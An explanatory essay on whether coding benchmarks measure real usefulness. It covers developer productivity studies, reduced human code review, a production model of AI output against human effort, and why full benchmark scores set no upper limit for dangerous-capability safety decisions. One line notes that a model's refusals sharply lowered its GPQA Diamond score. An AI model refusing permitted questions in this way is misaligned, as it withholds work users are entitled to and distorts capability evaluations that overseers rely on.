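Even good benchmarks can't measure how much a model helps its users. In early 2025, when the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. Quartz (2026) reports that the developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR later found signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered that evidence unreliable.

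He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

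Some of this might have happened without AI. The researchers therefore measured how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this measure, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and was 46 percent higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling was shared by all developers, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of it was due to AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even the 46 percent is uncertain. In older parts of the company's code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

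The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. But the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though their data would miss many defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

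Light review is common in open-source projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. A merge is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the decisions METR collected, for which a maintainer had to examine every change.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete,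 agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose that AI output A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally. With this elasticity, the result of one stage is:

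Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises Y by 21 percent. Even unlimited A raises Y by only 26 percent, because people still have to do their share of the work. A model that scores 100 percent on a coding benchmark could therefore leave the number of releases almost unchanged if it only speeds up writing code. The gain would be larger if models could also review code, as they increasingly did at He and colleagues' company.

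The study covers public projects, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. It also can't measure quality directly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need longer to find them. Agents that work alone had been widely available for less than a year, so some of the code may not have been released yet.

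### How far scores track usefulness

Benchmarks plausibly measure real ability better than these gaps suggest. Scores on different benchmarks move together, so forecasters can use one to predict another. A model that improves on dozens of tests written by different people has probably gained a more general ability than any one of them measures.

Across seven models with scores in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the correlation between FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older test of command-line work, is 0.80. Without the weakest model, it falls to 0.58. Six of the seven models scored between 88 and 93 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the test barely distinguished them. SWE-2 came first on it with 92.8 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 89.9, but on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3 percent and Astra 57.9.

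The correlation between benchmarks supports using scores to rank models whose results are far apart. It is weaker evidence of how well any of those models would do a job, because benchmarks tend to leave out the same parts of real work. Most have clear instructions and a quick automatic check, so a model could improve on all of them without getting better at handling a vague request.

Another argument is that higher-scoring models are more useful in practice. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the gains grew with each generation of tools, and their timing followed major model launches. Newer models also did better with METR's maintainers. The study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three releases, but this is weak evidence against the argument, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. I think higher-scoring models are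 more useful, but the studies don't show by how much, such as how much more software a company gets from a model that scores 90 percent instead of 80.

Companies that buy models seem to agree that scores are not enough. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story meant to promote its models, Silas Alberti of Cognition says "we trust no eval". His company has seen models do well on a benchmark and then fail in use, so its engineers test each new model with a day of real work. Alberti also helped create the FrontierCode benchmark, so he presumably sees some value in scores.

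The last argument is that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice what AI Digest's respondents had forecast, which suggests that customers found the models useful. But revenue measures what customers spend, and their output can grow much more slowly. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The company presumably thought the extra work was worth the price, but using the supplier's revenue to estimate the growth in output there would have given a figure about 12 times too high.

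### Why a full benchmark gives no upper limit

For safety decisions, a low score is often more informative than a high one. Several AI companies have policies that require them, before releasing a model, either to show that it can't do certain dangerous tasks or to add safeguards. If a model fails at tasks easier than a dangerous one, it probably can't do the dangerous one either.

Suppose a model solves none of 50 such tasks. The company can be reasonably confident that the model's true success rate is no higher than 5.8 percent, because a higher rate would produce 50 failures less than one time in 20. If the model instead solves all 50, then by the same calculation its success rate on tasks like these is probably at least 94 percent. That result sets no upper limit on what the model can do with harder tasks.

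A low score is good evidence of a model's limits only if the model made a real attempt and had suitable tools. Better agent software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, and refusals sharply lowered Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond.

By early 2026, AI models were scoring close to the maximum on several of the tests that companies relied on. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80 percent of the tasks that METR uses to measure task length. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval extended to 60 hours because few of the tasks were hard enough to make the model fail. Similarly, Anthropic could no longer use its earlier tests to rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, so it asked 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model couldn't.

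Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence to replace the full benchmarks. The most obvious is harder benchmarks, but these are expensive and slow to make. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, and models might master the tasks before the timing was finished.

Comparing transcripts of correct answers can recover some information from a saturated benchmark, but this method badly underestimated the first reasoning models. For a safety decision, underestimating capability is the more dangerous error because it would make a powerful new model look harmless.

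Uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI, measure its effect on real work more directly than benchmark scores do. They can take months, though, and a company may release a stronger model in the meantime. Surveys and expert forecasts are quicker, but forecasters often lack inside information, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

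Some researchers would test models on unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. Each problem can be used only once, since later models may train on the published solution, but several models can try the same batch on the day it comes out. Success would be strong evidence of ability, but failure would provide little reassurance, because a model that can't solve a problem no human expert has solved may still be able to do a great deal of harm.

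Another proposal is to give outside auditors access to a company's internal information and have them publish a summary of each model's abilities and risks. The auditors could examine how staff use a model, including on work that no benchmark covers. But the public would have to trust the auditors' judgement, because it could not see most of the evidence.
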